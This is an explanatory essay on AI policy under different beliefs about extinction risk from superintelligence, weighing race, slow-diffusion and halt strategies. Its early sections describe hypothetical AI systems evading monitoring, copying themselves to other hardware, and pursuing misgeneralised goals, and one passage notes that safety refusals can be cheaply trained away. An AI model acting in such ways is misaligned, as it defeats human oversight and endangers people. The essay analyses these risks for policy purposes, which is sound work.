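# How AI policy depends on whether superintelligence could cause human extinction

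## What does it mean to make AI policy depend on extinction risk?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most cognitive work at least as well as skilled people. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. A growing number of companies, including Meta and Alibaba, are trying to build one or the other, and governments have to decide whether to help them, hurry them, regulate them or stop them. Governments disagree about this for reasons such as money and rivalry, but also because they hold different beliefs about whether building a superintelligence could kill everyone.

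The risk of extinction depends more on the route people take to superintelligence than on superintelligence as such. A route includes who builds the system, how fast, and under what safeguards and agreements. Its extinction risk is the chance that taking it ends with the death of all people. A company working in secret to beat a competitor is on one route, and a slow international project with inspectors is on another. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review with contributions from over 100 experts, give a reason to expect the risk to differ between routes. How much harm a system can do depends on where people deploy it and what access and permissions they grant it, and competition pushes developers to spend less on safeguards. Someone can therefore think the company's route is reckless but find the international project's acceptable.

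### How a superintelligence could kill people

Most accounts begin with loss of control, when people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes a passive and an active form. In the passive form, firms and armies hand decisions to AI because those that hold back fall behind, until none of them can operate without it. In the active form, AI systems undermine the measures meant to contain them, for example by evading monitoring or copying themselves to other hardware.

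For the active version, Bengio and colleagues list three things that have to coincide: the capability to undermine control, a propensity to use that capability, and a deployment that gives the system the opportunity. The propensity can arise by accident, even though hardly anyone would set out to build it. Training adjusts a system until its behaviour scores well, and more than one disposition can produce behaviour that scores well. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Its goal, meaning only the outcome its behaviour steered towards, had matched the intended goal during training only because the coin was always there.

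A wrong goal matters far more in a system that can outplan everyone who might correct it than in a coin-collecting agent, because most goals take energy, materials and computing power, which people also use. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2026), in *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, give the example of a superintelligence that covers the planet's surface with data centres and power plants, without necessarily targeting anyone. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) adds a biological argument that human life depends on many physical and chemical conditions, and most possible states of the Earth violate at least one of them, so a system powerful enough to transform the planet would probably make it unlivable unless someone had taken care to prevent that.

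A team at the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, started from the opposite hunch, that people are too numerous, adaptable and spread out for AI to finish off. Michael Vermeer's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025), an opinion article in Scientific American, recounts what the team found when it looked for ways to kill literally everyone:

- Nuclear war would probably fall short, even with all of the world's 12,000-odd warheads.
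- A pathogen that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, though a combination of pathogens could probably come close to total lethality. The AI would still have to reach the communities that isolated themselves.
- A few hundred megatons of certain industrial greenhouse gases, less than the mass of plastic that people make in a year, would heat the Earth past habitability.

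To carry out any of these scenarios, an AI would need to have extinction as an objective, control the relevant physical systems, persuade people to help, hide what it was doing, and keep operating after society collapsed. Vermeer calls this very hard but not impossible, and says that none of the team's scenarios could happen by accident.

This is in tension with ARCHES, where extinction is a side effect, but the two start from different assumptions. RAND's hypothetical AI has to use known threats against a functioning civilisation, while ARCHES considers an AI that people already cannot stop. How difficult extinction looks depends heavily on whether people have already lost control.

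Losing control of AI might not lead to extinction. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes that computer viruses have long spread almost irreversibly without bringing down the internet, and that researchers have described only in broad terms how loss of control could lead to catastrophe. AI could also cause extinction without escaping human control. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) sorts scenarios by who, if anyone, intends the deaths (a state, an institution, an individual, or the AI itself), and in several of them the AI does exactly what its user asks.

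### The conditional form

Making AI policy depend on extinction risk means holding that we should adopt policy P if some route R carries a real extinction risk, and policy Q if it does not. A risk is "real" here if it is large enough, given the stakes, to change which policy is best. P might be a halt to the development of more capable AI, and Q might be fast development under ordinary product regulation.

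Neither statement implies that R is dangerous. Two doctors can agree that a bacterial infection calls for antibiotics and a viral one does not, and still disagree about which kind a patient has. Two groups writing about AI had a similar disagreement in 2025. One group of forecasters wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates its own research and soon transforms the world. Another pair wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, which predicts that AI will spread gradually, as electricity did. In a joint essay, Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), both groups agreed that if strong AGI (roughly, AI that can do virtually everything top humans can, but faster and cheaper) arrived within a decade, things would not be normal at all. They still disagreed about whether it would arrive that soon. The first group's median dates for strong AGI were 2030, 2033 and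 2035, while the second expected people to outperform the best AI at many jobs for at least 50 years.

The if-then statements can themselves be wrong, and some people reject them. Vermeer grants that extinction is possible but still opposes shutting AI development down, arguing that people care a great deal about the benefits and should not give them up to avoid a highly uncertain catastrophe. Amadori and co-authors point out in a summary of their paper, *Three main views on the future of AI*, that someone who expects no superintelligence soon may still want firm regulation, because weaker AI is also dangerous. People may therefore disagree about policy because they disagree about the facts or about what follows from them, and evidence about AI will settle only the first kind of disagreement.

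### Two probabilities that people confuse

Suppose an official says that there is a 20% risk. This could mean that the route is certainly dangerous and kills everyone one time in five. It could also mean that the official gives 20% credence to the whole idea that the route is dangerous. These are different claims, and the arithmetic for keeping them apart is short. Let D stand for "this route is dangerous" and X for extinction. Then:

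Pr(X) = Pr(D) × Pr(X | D) + Pr(not D) × Pr(X | not D)

The first term multiplies a person's confidence that the route is dangerous by the chance of extinction if it is. If someone is 30% confident that the route is dangerous, puts the chance of extinction at 20% if it is, and sees no risk otherwise, their total is 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06, or 6%. That person could truthfully answer "30%", "20%" or "6%", depending on how the interviewer phrased the question.

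A government would also want to know the two probabilities behind the total. A 30% chance that the route is dangerous and a 20% chance of extinction if it is give a total risk of 6%. The total is also 6% if the route is certainly dangerous and the chance of extinction is 6%. In the first case, studying whether the route is dangerous could lower the risk to zero or raise it to 20%, so the study might be well worth waiting for. In the second, the study wouldn't help because the answer is already known. Better safeguards would reduce the 20%, while evidence about whether the route is dangerous could raise or lower the 30%.

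Setting the last term to zero was a convenience. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) uses the same formula and explains why doing this is seldom safe when the stakes are extreme. An expert who calculates that a disaster has a one-in-a-billion chance has calculated the chance assuming that the argument is sound. Suppose the argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of containing a flaw, and the disaster has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening if it does. The overall risk is then just over one in a million, a thousand times the expert's figure. In the example above, a leftover risk of one in a thousand on the "safe" branch raises the total only from 6% to 6.07%. The correction matters much more to someone who thinks extinction is impossible. If that person allows a 5% chance of being mistaken, and a 20% risk of extinction in that case, their estimate should be 1%.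 The same reasoning lowers the estimates of people who are almost certain of extinction.

Neither probability measures how bad the outcome would be. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues for considering likelihood and severity separately, because an unlikely event can deserve as much worry as a likely one if its consequences are bad enough.

### Why the answer can reverse a policy

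Whether superintelligence could cause human extinction can change the direction of AI policy as well as its strength. Most other facts in technology policy change only how strong a policy is. If AI destroys more jobs than expected, for example, a government spends more on retraining.

If a government's companies are a year ahead of everyone else's and can control what they build, that lead may be very valuable. AI that can do AI research would widen it, and the leader could use its AI to build weapons and defences that no rival could match. The result could be what strategists call a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to overpower every rival. On these assumptions, each month saved in developing AI makes the country more secure.

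Now suppose the builders cannot control the system. Building it first then gives them no advantage, because they would not control its power, and the result would be the same if a rival built it first. Subsidies, looser rules and extra chips, which made sense if the builders could control the system, now bring the disaster closer. Racing more cautiously would only delay the disaster, unless the builders used the time to learn how to control the system.

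Many AI policies make sense whether or not superintelligence could cause human extinction. The Asterisk essay, written jointly by people with differing views, supports independent audits, stronger whistleblower protection and keeping current AI from autonomously controlling nuclear weapons. The policies that reverse depending on extinction risk are about how fast to develop AI and whether to build superintelligence at all.

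### Three expert views and the facts that divide them

Amadori and colleagues sort expert opinion into three "doctrines". The dominance doctrine holds that the first actor to build superintelligence will control it and gain a decisive strategic advantage. The extinction doctrine holds that humanity will lose control of superintelligence, likely leading to extinction or permanent disempowerment. The replacement doctrine holds that AI will take over much human work without overturning the economic or geopolitical order, and without killing everyone.

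The three positions come from two factual disputes. The first is over how powerful AI will become, and how soon. Anyone who expects it to stay well short of superintelligence for the foreseeable future falls in the replacement camp, whatever they think about control. The second dispute, among those who expect superintelligence soon, is over whether people can control it. According to Amadori and colleagues, virtually all of them accept that a superintelligence built before anyone has solved alignment (the problem of making AI act on its operators' goals) would escape control. The dominance camp wants to win the race and is betting that the solution will arrive in time, so its disagreement with those who want to call off the race is largely about when alignment will be solved.

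Countries that hold different doctrines could easily alarm one another. A country that believes in dominance might take extreme measures to stop others from building advanced AI, and one that believes in replacement would find those measures unnecessary and provocative.

All four authors work for organisations that campaign on this risk or have close ties to one that does. Two are at ControlAI, which describes itself in its *2025 Impact report* as a non-profit working to avert extinction risks from superintelligence. It briefs members of the US Congress on the need to prohibit superintelligence globally. The other two are at Conjecture, an alignment company that one of them, Gabriel Alfour, founded with Connor Leahy and Sid Black. Leahy now directs ControlAI's work in the United States. These ties are a reason to be careful with the paper's claims about how many experts hold each view, but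 less of a reason to distrust its two dividing questions, which a sceptic could use just as well.

The paper's categories overlap. It cites Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, as a source for the dominance view, as an example of the replacement view, and among people who put a substantial probability on catastrophe. A reader of the authors' summary complained that it leaves out people who hope to merge with AI and those who think a superintelligence with benign but non-human values could leave humanity a reasonable future.

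Michael Nielsen, a scientist who has written on quantum computing and neural networks, argues in *ASI existential risk* (2025) that the fundamental issue is the power superintelligence gives whoever or whatever wields it, rather than whether it escapes control. His example is a doomsday cultist who asks a superintelligence to design an airborne virus as contagious as measles and as lethal as Ebola. Developers could train their systems to refuse, but Nielsen responds that refusals are cheap to remove and that some militaries and open-source groups will not want the restrictions. He cites researchers who spent a few hundred dollars retraining an openly available model to be far more helpful with pandemic agents. He thinks the strongest objection to his argument is that institutions will adapt, as they did to the ozone hole. He accepts this for the short term but doubts it beyond that, because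 it works only if new dangers appear slowly enough for institutions to keep up.

This draws on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis", that there may be some undiscovered technology that is cheap, easy to make, and capable of ending humanity. Superintelligence would speed up its discovery. In a later essay, *Which Future?* (2026), Nielsen treats loss of control as a special case in which the superintelligence is itself such a technology.

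If Nielsen is right, the camps should not be divided by whether they think superintelligence can be controlled, because a perfectly obedient superintelligence could still be deadly once enough people had one. He also argues that much alignment research makes matters worse, because it makes AI easier to sell and so speeds up its development. One reader objected that developers could align a superintelligence to a principle such as never creating technology that human institutions cannot keep up with. That would help if every superintelligence had such a principle, but Nielsen is worried about the ones that would not, which the objection does not address.

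Nielsen also thinks well-informed people disagree so widely because they differ in how much proof they need before an argument built from simplified models and rules of thumb should persuade them. In the earlier example, they disagree about the 30 more than the 20. He finds the usual explanation, self-interest, too glib, since many of the worried have given up fortunes and the unworried have as much interest in staying alive as anyone. He compares the disagreement to climate science in the early twentieth century, when Svante Arrhenius and Knut Ångström reached opposite conclusions about carbon dioxide because each trusted a different toy model. Satisfactory models began to appear only in the 1950s and 1960s, and scientists did not reach consensus until the 1980s and 1990s. Nielsen adds that superintelligence may be even harder to model, because it could act in some decisive way that people,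 being less intelligent, cannot predict.

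## What should states do if superintelligence would not threaten human survival?

Extinction might not be a danger for either of two reasons, which push governments in nearly opposite directions. People might build superintelligence and keep it under control, in which case its owner would hold the most powerful technology ever made. The dominance doctrine is based on this scenario. Or AI might spread through the economy over decades and remain a set of tools that ordinary institutions can manage, which is the basis of the replacement doctrine.

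### If people can build superintelligence and control it

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for building superintelligence before rival states do in *Situational Awareness* (2024), a book-length series of essays. He takes loss of control seriously and wants time to work on it. But most of his argument in the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail* would hold even if superintelligence proved easy to control.

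Once AI systems can do AI research as well as people, the argument goes, their owner can run enormous numbers of them. In another chapter, *IV. The Project*, Aschenbrenner imagines a hundred million AGIs making a decade's progress in a year. *Summary of Situational Awareness*, a forum post that condenses the series, puts the gap between AGI and vastly superhuman AI at about one year. The country that reaches AGI first also gets this acceleration first, so a lead of a few months could become very large while its rival still depends on human researchers.

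Superintelligent researchers would also work on weapons, and Aschenbrenner thinks they could make a century of progress in military technology in under ten years. His example of a decisive technological lead is the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but the US-led coalition was 20 to 30 years ahead in technologies such as sensors and guided munitions. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours. It lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and at least 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive. It might even defeat nuclear deterrence, because better sensors could find missile submarines and swarms of tiny drones could disable an enemy's warheads.

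Aschenbrenner cares so much about who wins because a dictator's victory might be permanent. Dictators have always depended on soldiers and police who might refuse orders, but a ruler whose robot army always obeyed would no longer face coups or uprisings. Aschenbrenner says this worries him partly because he doesn't know what the right values are, so he wants to keep institutions that let people notice and correct mistakes. He also thinks China could win, because in a decade it had added about as much electricity capacity as the whole United States has, it could make adequate chips, and it could steal the rest from American labs.

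He concludes that the United States and its allies need a comfortable lead, perhaps two years. With a lead of only two months, neither side would dare to pause. Once an American victory was certain, the US would promise to leave China and others alone and share the peaceful benefits with them if they agreed to nonproliferation and safety rules.

The step from research to weapons is the weakest in Aschenbrenner's argument. The coalition beat Iraq with thousands of finished weapons and crews who had trained on them, and better designs alone would not have been enough. A superintelligence could presumably design a better drone very quickly, but somebody would still have to make a million of them. Aschenbrenner answers that robots would build the factories. That may be right, but the timing of the advantage would then depend on robotics and raw materials as well as on AI. He also suggests that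 superhuman hacking, which needs no factories, might be enough to shut down an opponent's forces. Lawfare noted that he was raising millions of dollars for an investment fund based on his thesis, which is a reason to check his forecasts but doesn't affect whether one step of the argument follows from another.

The idea soon reached Congress. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress, published 32 recommendations, the first of which, MeriTalk reported, was to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" for acquiring AGI. The commission also wanted the Pentagon to give the project a "DX rating", which makes suppliers fill a programme's orders first. According to USCC's *2024 Executive Summary* (2024), its mandate is to report on the security implications of trade and economic relations with China, so it is unsurprising that it saw AGI as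 a prize in the rivalry between the two countries. A year later it applied similar reasoning to quantum computing, arguing that whoever leads in quantum technology and AI "will control the encryption of the digital economy", as quoted in Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025).

### What staying ahead would take

Aschenbrenner expects electricity to be the main bottleneck. In *IIIa. Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, he projects that by about 2030 the largest cluster of AI chips will draw 100 gigawatts, roughly a fifth of what the United States now generates. He calculates that natural gas could supply this with about $100 billion of power plants and about 1,200 new wells, which 40 rigs could drill in ten months at three wells a month each. His schedule has held up so far. He tentatively projected a one-gigawatt cluster for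 2026, and the research group Epoch AI, in *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (September 2026), put the largest operating site at 946 megawatts.

Aschenbrenner thinks the obstacles to building data centres in America are mostly legal, so he wants exemptions from environmental review, federal permits for transmission lines and access to federal land. AI companies want much the same. Anthropic has proposed putting data centres on land that belongs to the Defense and Energy Departments, and pointed out that China added over 400 gigawatts of power in one year while the United States added several dozen. Aschenbrenner insists that the data centres be in America or a close ally, because a host government could seize them.

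All of this would be wasted if China could copy the result. A trained model is a file of numbers, called weights, so anyone who steals the file has the model. Harris and Harris, in *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), assert that China has almost certainly penetrated all the leading American labs. Outsiders can't easily check that claim, but one successful theft could erase a lead that cost hundreds of billions of dollars. Aschenbrenner doubts that any private company could protect itself against a determined state. He wants the leading labs to merge into a government-backed project, with vetted staff in secure buildings, and compares the arrangement to the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin.

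He supports export controls on advanced chips but does not expect them to be enough. In 2024 he estimated that Huawei's AI chips cost only two or three times as much as Nvidia's for the same performance, and making the chips is a small part of a data centre's cost. On these figures, the controls make China's effort more expensive but not impossible.

His alliances have two layers. Britain, Japan, South Korea and the NATO countries would pool researchers, chips and money, much as Churchill and Roosevelt agreed to pool resources for the atomic bomb in the secret Quebec Agreement. A wider group, including some non-democracies, would give up building superintelligence. In return, they would receive its peaceful uses and a promise that the alliance would not attack them with it. This follows the nuclear nonproliferation system, under which countries that agree not to build the bomb get help with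 nuclear power.

### If AI spreads slowly

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue from the history of technology that AI will probably transform society over decades. They use "normal" to include technologies with large effects, such as electricity and the internet.

"AI as Normal Technology" distinguishes inventing AI methods from developing products, and both from the slower process of people changing how they work. Methods can advance very fast without products and working practices keeping up. Factories gained little from electric motors for nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station, until owners redesigned buildings and jobs around them. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours.

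Where mistakes are dangerous, adoption is slower still. The software company Epic's tool for predicting sepsis did well in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so the test data partly gave away the answer. Hospitals need time to find such faults before they can rely on a tool, however good the underlying method is.

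Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI will keep getting more capable. They deny that capability has to turn into power, by which they mean the ability to change the world, because people decide what access a system gets. They would rely on methods that engineers already use:

- audits before and during use
- monitoring that calls in a person when something looks wrong
- permissions limited to what the task requires
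- automatic shut-offs

They expect this kind of supervision to make up a growing share of human work, mainly because badly controlled AI makes too many errors to be good business. They cite self-driving cars, where Waymo, the most cautious of the large companies, took the lead, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber sold its self-driving unit. They admit that poor control did not hurt social media companies in the same way, because a social harm is much harder to trace to a recommendation algorithm than a crash is to a car.

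#### Resilience in place of nonproliferation

They therefore recommend resilience, society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm, whatever its source. A resilient government prepares to limit damage rather than trying to predict which AI system will cause it. For instance, it strengthens computer security so that criminals who use AI to write scam emails still face spam filters and browser protections.

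Narayanan and Kapoor sort resilience policies into four groups. The first protects democratic foundations such as a free press. The second builds capacity through research funding, technical staff in government and transparency rules for developers. The third consists of direct protections such as early warning systems, incident reporting and whistleblower protections. Narayanan and Kapoor think these three groups help whatever happens with AI. The fourth, which includes releasing models openly and having several regulators instead of one, would help if AI is a normal technology but could make a superintelligence harder to control. They recommend pursuing these policies cautiously and being ready to change course.

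They reject nonproliferation, meaning policies that limit how many actors can obtain powerful AI, such as chip export controls, licences to build models, and bans on open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download). They argue that the know-how is already widespread and training keeps getting cheaper, so enforcement would have to become steadily harsher. They also think relying on a few models is dangerous. In the 2000s, worms spread so widely because so many computers ran Windows, and a flaw in an AI model that everyone uses could spread the same way.

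### How the slow view has held up

AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, published the fullest rebuttal to the essay in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025). The group expects AI to improve itself until arguments about what it can't do no longer matter, but it also answers the essay's arguments on their own terms. Events in 2026 have tested several of the disputed points.

The AI Futures Project says that Narayanan and Kapoor judged the speed of adoption by the most cautious users, when the boldest users set the pace. Hospitals may take years to approve a sepsis tool, but 76% of doctors in one study were already using ChatGPT to help with clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their institutions to approve it. The most important adopters in the project's scenario are AI labs, governments and armies.

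The slow view has held up best here. Access has certainly spread fast, with OpenAI reporting 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (September 2026). But Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% and software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026). Downloads did not rise to match. This is roughly what we would expect if the bottleneck is everything around the technology.

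AI research is a harder case for Narayanan and Kapoor, because AI labs don't have to persuade an outside customer, such as a hospital board, before using their own products. They expected AI research to be automated gradually, and they thought the speed of new methods mattered little because benefits and harms come from deployment. The AI Futures Project agrees that growth will be gradual but adds that exponential growth is gradual too. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. The exact share is uncertain because the estimate rests on ratings by the company's own models, but a rise on that scale in six months is hard to reconcile with diffusion over decades.

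The most doubtful premise is that human performance is already close to the limit in many important tasks. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, because chance limits how accurate any forecast can be. The AI Futures Project agreed that there is a limit but saw no reason for it to sit exactly at the human level. In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting tournament open to people and machines, as AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026). Professional forecasters working as a team have not yet lost to AI. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026) found a statistical tie between ten of them and the ten best bots, whereas bots trailed by 20 points in spring 2025.

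Mathematics has moved even faster. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), an analysis on the forum LessWrong, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in six months, during a wave of AI results. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that mathematics resembles chess, where they always accepted that machines win, because a computer can easily check a proof and a wrong one hurts nobody. That is a fair reason to doubt that medicine or law will change as fast, but it is less reassuring about AI research, much of which also happens inside a computer.

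Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk because further research might show that the risk is zero, as new measurements did for an asteroid that was briefly given a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032. The AI Futures Project compares this attitude to early 2020, when some people thought a COVID pandemic was too speculative to prepare for. It also thinks that even a danger 50 years away would deserve some work now. It accepts that audits and monitoring are suitable for controlling AI of roughly human ability, but expects them to fail against AI that is far cleverer. None of these arguments shows that audits and monitoring would fail in a world where AI stays manageable.

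The group's complaint about armies does apply in that world. Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their essay. They see little reason for countries to race towards unsafe AI, because accidents mostly hurt the country that causes them, and they note that nuclear power, unlike nuclear weapons, never had an arms race. But the companies that make the best civilian AI also supply the armed forces, so a government worried about its rivals has to set civilian and military AI policy together. The slow view therefore covers domestic policy much more fully than foreign policy.

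### Where the two sets of policies conflict

| Policy | If superintelligence is near and controllable | If AI spreads slowly |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | Build power for giant clusters at top speed | Improve the grid so that more people can use AI |
| Leading labs | Merge them into a secure national project | Keep them competing and make them disclose more |
| Regulation | Government directs development | Several regulators oversee uses, sector by sector |
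| Workers | Secondary to winning | Training and stronger safety nets |
| Open-weight models | Release only those a couple of years old | Encourage releases, with caution |
| Chip exports | Restrict sales to rivals | Avoid controls whose aim is to limit who has AI |
| Other countries | Pool resources with allies, then offer rivals a deal | Cooperate on risks and compete at putting AI to use |

More electricity and better computer security are useful on both Aschenbrenner's view and Narayanan and Kapoor's. On domestic policy, they disagree most about whether to concentrate AI development. Aschenbrenner wants one project with one chain of command, which Narayanan and Kapoor consider a single point of failure.

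Chip controls make most sense in a race to train the best model first, where delaying a rival by even a few months could be decisive, and much less sense if states are competing to use AI best. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), a research paper from the commission that had called for an AGI project, describes China's effort largely as one of using AI. Chinese factories that adopt open models generate industrial data, which helps to improve the next round of AI. Open models also need less computing power to deploy, so China can do this with fewer advanced chips. The paper warns that even successful controls on training might not stop China from gaining an advantage this way. A government that expects AI to spread slowly through the economy would worry more about AI use in its own factories than about Nvidia's chip sales.

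The conflict is sharper over open-weight models, because nobody can recall a model after releasing it. Aschenbrenner says that publishing the best models would give them to China and to terrorists. Narayanan and Kapoor favor open releases, which they say weaken monopolies and let more people look for flaws. The AI Futures Project doubts that wider access helps governments respond to a shock, and suggests that sanctions are easier to impose through a few large banks than through thousands of cryptocurrencies.

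Aschenbrenner would still allow the release of models a couple of years behind the best, which seems a reasonable compromise. If organisations take decades to adopt a technology, most of them lose little by using a version that is two years old. The delay would mainly hurt people defending computer networks, who need tools as good as the attackers', and a government could arrange early access for them.

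### Whether racing follows even without extinction

If AI spreads slowly, there is no point at which one country wins, so there is nothing to race for. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) defines racing as acting mainly to get AGI before anyone else, and points out that countries don't race to a particular level of GDP. Controllable superintelligence is a harder case, because a country may benefit from getting it first. The paper argues that racing for it would be against a country's interests even if the country expected to win.

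One reason is the risk of war. A government that expects a rival to gain the power to dominate it has a motive to attack while it still can. AI that could locate submarines and missile launchers would increase the risk, because nuclear powers afraid of losing their weapons would have to react faster to ambiguous warnings.

Another risk is that the person or small group controlling the winner's AGI could turn it on everyone else, including their fellow citizens. Aschenbrenner worries about this with private companies, whose chief executives he thinks could stage a coup, but he trusts the constitutional checks on an American government project. One check he mentions is that generals can refuse illegal orders. That check would be much weaker once the army consisted of obedient robots, as he fears would happen in a dictatorship.

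Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also doubt that coming first would bring a decisive strategic advantage. AI may not be able to overpower AI that is just one level less capable, so the winner might need a very long lead. Rivals could shorten that lead by stealing the model, or by sabotaging or bombing the data centre. They add that new military technology has usually been slow to change the balance of power, partly because armies need it in large numbers.

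They summarise the argument in a series of payoff tables for two countries that each either race or hold back. The numbers matter only for their order:

| Step in the argument | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Add the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Add doubts about a decisive advantage | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
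| Add the benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

In the top row, each country does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would prefer that neither raced. Making a race more dangerous does not change this. Racing still yields 1 rather than 0 if the other country races, and 4 rather than 3 if it holds back. The incentive changes only when both holding back becomes worth more to a country than racing alone. In the bottom row, a country should hold back if it expects the other to, and race otherwise.

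The argument therefore depends less on extinction than it first appears to. Ruling out loss of control removes some of the dangers in the second row, including takeover by misaligned AI, but the change in incentive did not come from that row. Doubts about a decisive advantage remain, as does the value of avoiding a war. The payoff in the bottom row could also be lower than 5, as long as it is above 3.

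Assuming that superintelligence is controllable does weaken one part of their case. If AI starts improving itself very fast, a small lead could become a huge one before rivals have time to respond with theft or bombing. Their main answer is that such rapid improvement would raise the risk of losing control, and a country that had lost control of its AI would have no advantage. Under this assumption that answer fails, and they would have to argue instead that weapons take a long time to build and that rivals would act early.

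Aschenbrenner gives the best reply to supporters of an agreement to hold back, which he thinks would not last. He contrasts it with the nuclear arms control of the 1980s, which left each side with thousands of warheads, so neither could have won by cheating. A country that secretly broke an agreement on superintelligence might gain total superiority within months. Both governments would know this, and each would suspect the other of planning to cheat. He therefore thinks a large American lead is safer than a balance of power.

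This reply is strong if a lead of a few months would be decisive, but a decisive lead would also make war more likely. The other side would have strong reason to prevent a lead that guaranteed its defeat, and Aschenbrenner himself expects "tremendous" incentives to strike first. He proposes promising the loser that it will be left alone, but the loser would have to trust a country that was about to become strong enough to break any promise. If the advantage is smaller or slower to arrive, both the promise and winning the race matter less.

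Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race regardless. They think such certainty is unrealistic, and that racing could persuade a hesitant rival to race too. Citing work by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, they say that neither China's public statements nor its known investments showed a race to AGI in 2025. The emphasis on factories in USCC's 2026 paper is consistent with this, though none of this evidence would reveal a secret programme. A government that can't tell whether its rival is racing could still secure the labs, the part of Aschenbrenner's programme that protects a lead without speeding up AI development. That would make theft harder and alarm rivals less than a crash programme would.

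## What should states do if building superintelligence carries a real risk of extinction?

A government has reason to fear a rival's success in building superintelligence even if people can control it. If superintelligence can escape control, the government also has reason to fear the rival's accidents, which could kill its own citizens instead of only setting the rival back. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) point out in *Superintelligence Strategy* that a rival's project then threatens a state's survival however it turns out, because the rival may either lose control of its system or keep control and use it to dominate everyone else.

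If a superintelligence project in any country could cause human extinction, even a government that cares only about its own people should spend its safety budget wherever the money most reduces the total risk, including abroad. Suppose two countries each have a project with a 10% chance of causing extinction, and the two chances are independent. The chance that at least one project causes extinction is 19%. Cutting the risk from either project to 2% lowers the total to about 12%, so a country benefits as much from helping its rival make that cut as from making it at home.

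Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that any country that learns how to align a superintelligence has a reason to tell the others, because no state gains if a rival loses control of one. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, which hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The precedent is imperfect because these links don't make the weapons more powerful, whereas methods that make AI follow instructions also make it more useful. Sharing those methods could help a rival build AI faster as well as more safely.

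A state that fears both extinction and domination by a rival has a strong reason to want everyone to stop building superintelligence, provided it can check that they have. Stopping would remove both threats, whereas a rival that built superintelligence safely could still dominate everyone else.

### Four routes and how each could fail

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) describes four routes the world might take and rates each for four dangers. One danger is "lock-in", in which the world gets stuck with something terrible, such as a permanent global dictatorship. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, and regard loss of control as the default outcome of building superintelligence soon.

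| Route | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch and halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

The ratings are the authors' judgements, and it is a little suspicious that the halt does at least as well as every other route in every column. It rates so well mainly because they assume countries have already agreed to it, and they list the difficulty of reaching that agreement separately, as a drawback. A fairer comparison would include the chance that countries try to arrange a halt and fail.

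#### Off switch and halt

An off switch is the ability to stop dangerous AI work anywhere in the world. It includes ways of finding such projects, laws for closing them, and an institution with the authority to decide. A halt is the use of that switch. Barnett and Scher want governments to build the switch now even if they aren't yet willing to halt, because people who doubt that AI could cause extinction might still want to be able to shut down a terrorist's AI project or a system that has escaped.

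One proposed halt would have three stages. Governments might first have to deal with an emergency, such as an AI that has copied itself out of its developer's computers. Next would come a pause of months or years, which the United States might begin alone. The pause would give governments time to set up a global moratorium that could last for decades. People could keep using narrow AI in medicine and biology, and a cautious international project might eventually resume work on superintelligence.

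This could still end in catastrophe if governments used the switch too late, or if a secret project carried on without them. Cheaper training methods could allow projects too small to find to build dangerous AI. A new government could also withdraw from the halt. Barnett and Scher say a halt would have to be more durable than the Iran nuclear deal, which the United States abandoned after three years. The medium rating for lock-in reflects the worry that whoever controls the world's AI chips could abuse that power.

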